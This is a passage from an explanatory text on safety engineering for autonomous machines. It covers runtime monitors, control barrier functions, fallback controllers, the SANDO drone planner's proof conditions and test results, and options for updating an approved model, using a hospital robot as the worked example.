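The last step uses ordinary conditional probabilities, which are enough here because the monitor has to estimate how far to trust the detector given the current rain, not predict the effect of an intervention.

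Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance ran the monitor in the CARLA simulator while a program changed the weather. The monitor produced a confidence score as the car drove, but they do not report how often the score fell before a collision or how often it fell for no reason. The case study shows that the monitor can compute the score during a drive, but not whether it prevents accidents.

They also let a program learn the limits of the operational design domain from simulated drives, and some of the results look wrong. Their table measures fog by visibility in metres, so one learned rule appears to let the car exceed 56 km/h in heavy rain when visibility is below about 2.6 km, but not when the air is clearer. This is probably an accident of the simulated drives, much as the pilots' log made fast flight look safe. Engineers would need a physical reason for each learned limit before putting it in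 a monitor.

Engineers can also use the safety case to decide what to monitor. In *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023) suggest going through its assumptions and asking which changes would invalidate the argument. If a speech recogniser learned only from adult voices, a monitor should detect when a child speaks. If the argument assumes that the machine meets a certain kind of object once every ten hours, a monitor can count how often it does.

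These monitors check only conditions that somebody has listed, so none of them would detect the linen carts. Other monitors can detect an unlisted hazard through its effects. Picardi and colleagues recommend counting warning signs, such as emergency stops, and checking whether sensors that normally agree still do. A pedestrian who disappears from one video frame to the next also indicates a fault, because a real person can't move out of view that quickly.

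The hospital robot could use the same idea to detect a new floor polish, although its model has no variable for polish. From 1 metre per second on a dry floor, it should brake within 0.44 metres. If the polish lengthens the stopping distance to 0.60 metres, and ordinary stops vary by about 0.05 metres, the robot will detect the change within a few stops at doors, probably before it has to brake hard for a person.

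The problem with the carts is harder to detect. A monitor that counts close encounters across the whole hospital will record the expected 1%. One that counts them separately for each doorway might record three in ten passes at a door with a cart. At a rate of 1%, that would happen by chance only about once in 9,000 times, but by then three people have already stepped out in front of the robot.

### Limiting what the robot may do

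A monitor only raises an alarm, so something else has to change the robot's movement to protect the next person at that door, preferably without relying on the causal model. ISO's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on functional safety and AI systems, covers the use of safety functions without AI to protect people from equipment that AI controls. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety-argument templates for the UK's defence laboratory, including one for a safety monitor built around a machine-learning component.

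A common way to design a safety filter is the control barrier function. This is a formula h for the safety margin, which is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the edge of danger. The filter allows an action only if

dh/dt ≥ −α h

where dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes and α is a positive constant that the engineers choose. A robot with a large margin may use it up quickly. As the margin shrinks, the robot has to use it up more and more slowly, so the margin never falls below zero.

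For the hospital robot, a suitable margin is the distance to the nearest person minus the braking distance:

h = d − k v²

On a wet floor k is 0.89, so at 1 metre per second the braking distance is 0.89 metres. With α set to 0.5 per second, the filter responds to a person standing in the robot's path as follows:

| Distance to the person | Margin h | What the filter requires |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 2.11 m | Nothing: the robot may keep its speed |
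| 2 m | 1.11 m | Braking at 0.25 m/s² or more |
| 0.89 m | 0 m | Full braking, at 0.56 m/s² |

Two metres from the person, a robot that kept its speed would lose margin at 1 metre per second, but the formula allows a loss of only 0.55 metres per second. Gentle braking is enough to meet that limit. Full braking always satisfies the formula in this example, because the braking distance then shrinks as fast as the distance to the person. A real filter would also allow for the delay before the brakes engage.

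The filter does not use the reason a person is in the corridor, so it works as well beside a linen cart as anywhere else. It cannot help if the person steps out closer than the robot's stopping distance. It also depends on the value of k. If the filter used the dry-floor value of 0.44 on a wet floor, it would calculate a margin of 26 cm for a person 0.7 metres away, when the robot would need 19 cm more than that distance to stop. Using the wet-floor value everywhere is safest, though the robot will sometimes brake earlier than it has to. That value should come from the braking tests, so that an error in the causal model cannot affect the filter.

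The formula above also assumes that the person stands still. If the person walks towards the robot, the margin can shrink even under full braking, so the filter must assume a maximum speed for people. The filter also cannot react to someone its sensors miss. Its own laser scanner or bumper switch would let it respond in some cases where the camera fails.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

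When adjusting one command at a time is not enough, for example because the main planner has crashed or keeps heading for a blocked exit, a fallback controller takes over. It may do something as simple as braking in a straight line, which makes it much easier to verify than a planner with a causal model. The safety case can then focus on the fallback and the rule for switching to it.

The robot has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still succeed. Suppose the robot moves at 1 metre per second, checks its situation ten times a second and needs 0.2 seconds to hand over. It may travel 0.3 metres before the fallback starts to brake, and on a wet floor it needs another 0.89 metres to stop, so it has to switch while at least 1.19 metres are free. *Rethinking World Models* lists whether the fallback can still succeed among the checks to make before each action, along with whether the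 latest observations are fresh and whether the model applies to the situation.

### Guaranteeing a safe path without a causal model

*SANDO* (Kondo, Tordesillas and colleagues, 2026), a drone planner from MIT, plans flights among moving obstacles without a model of why the obstacles move. It assumes only that they cannot exceed a certain speed.

The drone scans its surroundings with a laser and divides space into small cubes that are free, occupied or unknown. A rough search finds a route to the goal that avoids crowded areas. The planner then divides the next part of the flight into short periods, five in the test flights. For a period that ends t seconds from now, it enlarges each moving obstacle on every side by

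v t + ε + r

where v is the highest speed the obstacle could have, ε is an allowance for errors in its measured position, and r is the drone's own size, measured from its centre. Whatever lies outside the enlarged obstacles is safe for that period, whichever way they move. Unknown space counts as occupied, and the planner enlarges its edges too, in case something comes out of it. Finally, the planner looks for a smooth path that stays inside the safe space of each period. It chooses the curves in such a way that they cannot leave this space even for an instant.

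On the physical drone, v was 0.6 metres per second, ε was 0.3 metres and r was 0.45 metres. If each period lasted half a second, the planner would enlarge obstacles by 1.05 metres for the first period and 2.25 metres for the fifth. A more cautious planner could use the largest figure for every period, but it would often find no path. In the densest simulated scenes, that version completed 30% of its runs, while SANDO completed all of them.

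Kondo and colleagues prove that the drone will not hit anything before the end of its current plan, on these conditions:

- No obstacle moves faster than the limit.
- The error in each obstacle's measured position is no larger than the allowance.
- The drone does not underestimate an obstacle's size.
- The drone follows its planned path exactly.
- Any moving obstacle that the drone is not tracking is in space it has not yet seen.

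When the simulator supplied the true positions of the obstacles, SANDO reached the goal in all 30 runs, ten at each of three levels of crowding. When the drone had to find the obstacles with a simulated camera, it succeeded in eight, six and four of the ten runs at the three levels. Kondo and colleagues attribute most of the collisions to obstacles that the drone noticed too late. They had also left the allowance for position errors at zero in these runs, although the drone was estimating positions itself. The simulated camera had a narrower view than the real drone's laser, which made the test harder.

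The real drone made 18 flights without a collision, six among fixed obstacles and 12 among moving ones. The moving obstacles were foam shapes on wheeled platforms and, in one flight, a walking person. However, the conditions of the proof did not hold, and Kondo and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not strictly apply to the physical drone. In the four flights where the team could measure the error in an obstacle's position, it averaged about 0.3 metres for the platforms and 0.43 metres for the person, so the allowance of 0.3 metres was often too small. The drone also strayed from its planned path, typically by 0.2 to 0.6 metres.

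In the closest call, the drone started tracking an obstacle only 1.2 seconds before passing it. For the next 2.5 seconds, 78% of its attempts to find a new plan failed, so it kept following the old one. There were no collisions in twelve flights among moving obstacles, but a sample that small is compatible with a true collision rate of up to 22% per flight.

The speed limit assumed for obstacles matters most when a drone flies near people. Adults usually walk at about 1.4 metres per second, more than twice the limit used in the tests. At that speed, the danger zone would extend 4.25 metres on each side of a person by the end of a 2.5-second plan, enough to block the whole width of the 8-metre test area. A causal model that predicted where people were going could free some of this space, and Kondo and colleagues hope to use learned predictions to do so. But if the planner shrinks the danger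 zone because of a prediction, the safety guarantee depends on that prediction being right. It is safer to use the speed limit to rule out routes and let the causal model choose among the rest.

### Changing a model that somebody has approved

When the monitors show that a model no longer fits, it can be updated. The robot from Padua does this by itself, re-estimating crowds after two minutes of watching. But the updated model is not the one that was approved. Picardi and colleagues point out that retraining can invalidate the safety case, because nobody can reliably predict how a small change in the training data will affect a learned model. They write that current practice is to repeat the whole assessment.

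Standards for learned components are incomplete. Proposed European rules for aviation cover supervised and unsupervised learning but leave reinforcement learning and hybrid systems for later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. In June 2026, ISO's standard on functional safety and AI, ISO 22440, was still a draft, and the aviation standard ED-324/ARP6983 was due at the end of the year, according to ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026). Makers who want their robots to learn on site therefore have to build much of the safety argument themselves. They have three main options.

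The simplest protection is to freeze the model. The tests then still apply to the software in use, and nobody can corrupt the model through its sensor data, as simulated attackers did when they used marked obstacles against a drone that learned in flight. But the hospital can still change, so a robot with a frozen model needs good monitors, and it has to stop or work more cautiously when they detect that conditions have changed.

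The second option is to let the robot update certain numbers within limits that the engineers have tested. In the corridor model, a robot at 1 metre per second fails to stop only when someone steps out one metre ahead and either the floor is wet or detection is slow. If w is the share of the time that the floor is wet, the number of failures per 1,000 trips is

300 × 1% × [w + 0.01 × (1 − w)]

The model predicts 0.3 failures when w is 10%, and it predicts one failure, the hospital's limit, when w is about 33%. The engineers could let the robot set w to anything up to 25%, where the model predicts 0.8 failures.

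But they have to test the limits together. If they also let the robot double the share of people who step out one metre ahead, that change alone would give 0.7 failures. Both changes together would give 1.5, which is over the limit even though each number is within its own range. Small samples can also mislead the robot. If it crosses 20 stretches of floor and finds them all dry, it might set w to zero, but the floor could still be wet 14% of the time. The robot should use the cautious end of the range that fits its data. It could also lengthen its braking distance as soon as it measures a longer stop, and leave any shortening to the engineers.

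The safety filter can bias what a robot learns from its own log. If the filter slows the robot whenever people are near, most records of fast driving will come from empty corridors, and fast driving will look safe. The drone's cautious pilots had the same effect on its data. To correct for this, the robot has to record each time the filter intervenes and the sensor readings that triggered it.

The third option is to repeat only part of the assurance. Picardi and colleagues propose that people examine each change and redo only the parts of the safety case it affects. The model may not need to change if restricting the robot's operation is enough, for instance by keeping it out of a ward with a new floor polish. The proposal covers retraining away from the robot, so it does not yet offer a way to approve a model that changes as the robot moves from one corridor to the next.

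An explicit causal graph should make this option require less work, because it shows what depends on what. If a new floor polish changes only the braking distance, the engineers can repeat the braking tests and keep their evidence about how people behave. With a single large neural network, any output might have changed. The graph saves work only if it is right, and it could be wrong here if it leaves out an effect of the polish, since a shinier floor may also confuse the detector.

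A combination makes sense for the hospital robot. The engineers would freeze the graph and every number that the safety filter uses, let the robot update its estimate of how often floors are wet within tested limits, and repeat the relevant tests for any other change.

### When to slow down, stop or ask

According to *Rethinking World Models*, a machine considering an action can carry it out, revise it, gather more information, wait, or give it up. For example, a car about to turn left across traffic with a blocked view could go, change its timing, creep forward to see better, stay where it is, or abandon the turn.

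The hospital robot should slow down when a lower speed would restore its safety margin. If its floor sensor fails, for example, it can treat every floor as wet and keep driving at a lower speed. It should stop when no speed is safe, such as when its laser scanner fails and it can no longer detect people. Where it stops also matters, because a robot that blocks a fire door creates a new hazard. It should ask a person for help when it has time to wait safely for an answer and the person is likely to know more than it does, such as whether somebody can move a cart.

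Too much caution can also make the robot less safe. Suppose conditions are outside the design domain on one trip in 1,000, and the monitor catches 90% of these cases but also raises a false alarm on 1% of normal trips. Only about one alarm in 12 is then real, and busy nurses may start to wave the robot on without looking. The robot could make fewer calls by slowing down after a doubtful alarm and calling someone only if the doubt persists.

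A drone has fewer ways to wait. If SANDO finds no new plan, the drone finishes the old one and hovers, but the proof covers that position only until the old plan ends, and an obstacle may move there afterward. Kondo and colleagues mention a method that keeps a drone safe indefinitely by letting it fly away, but it works only in open space and if the drone is faster than every obstacle. The drone may also be unable to land if there are people below.

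Hovering also uses up the battery. Suppose a drone with a 15-minute battery detects after eight minutes that its model may be wrong, and it is four minutes from its landing place. It can wait three minutes for an operator's answer before it has to leave. Like the robot checking that it can still brake, the drone therefore has to check throughout the flight that it can still reach a safe place to land, with enough charge in reserve for a headwind.
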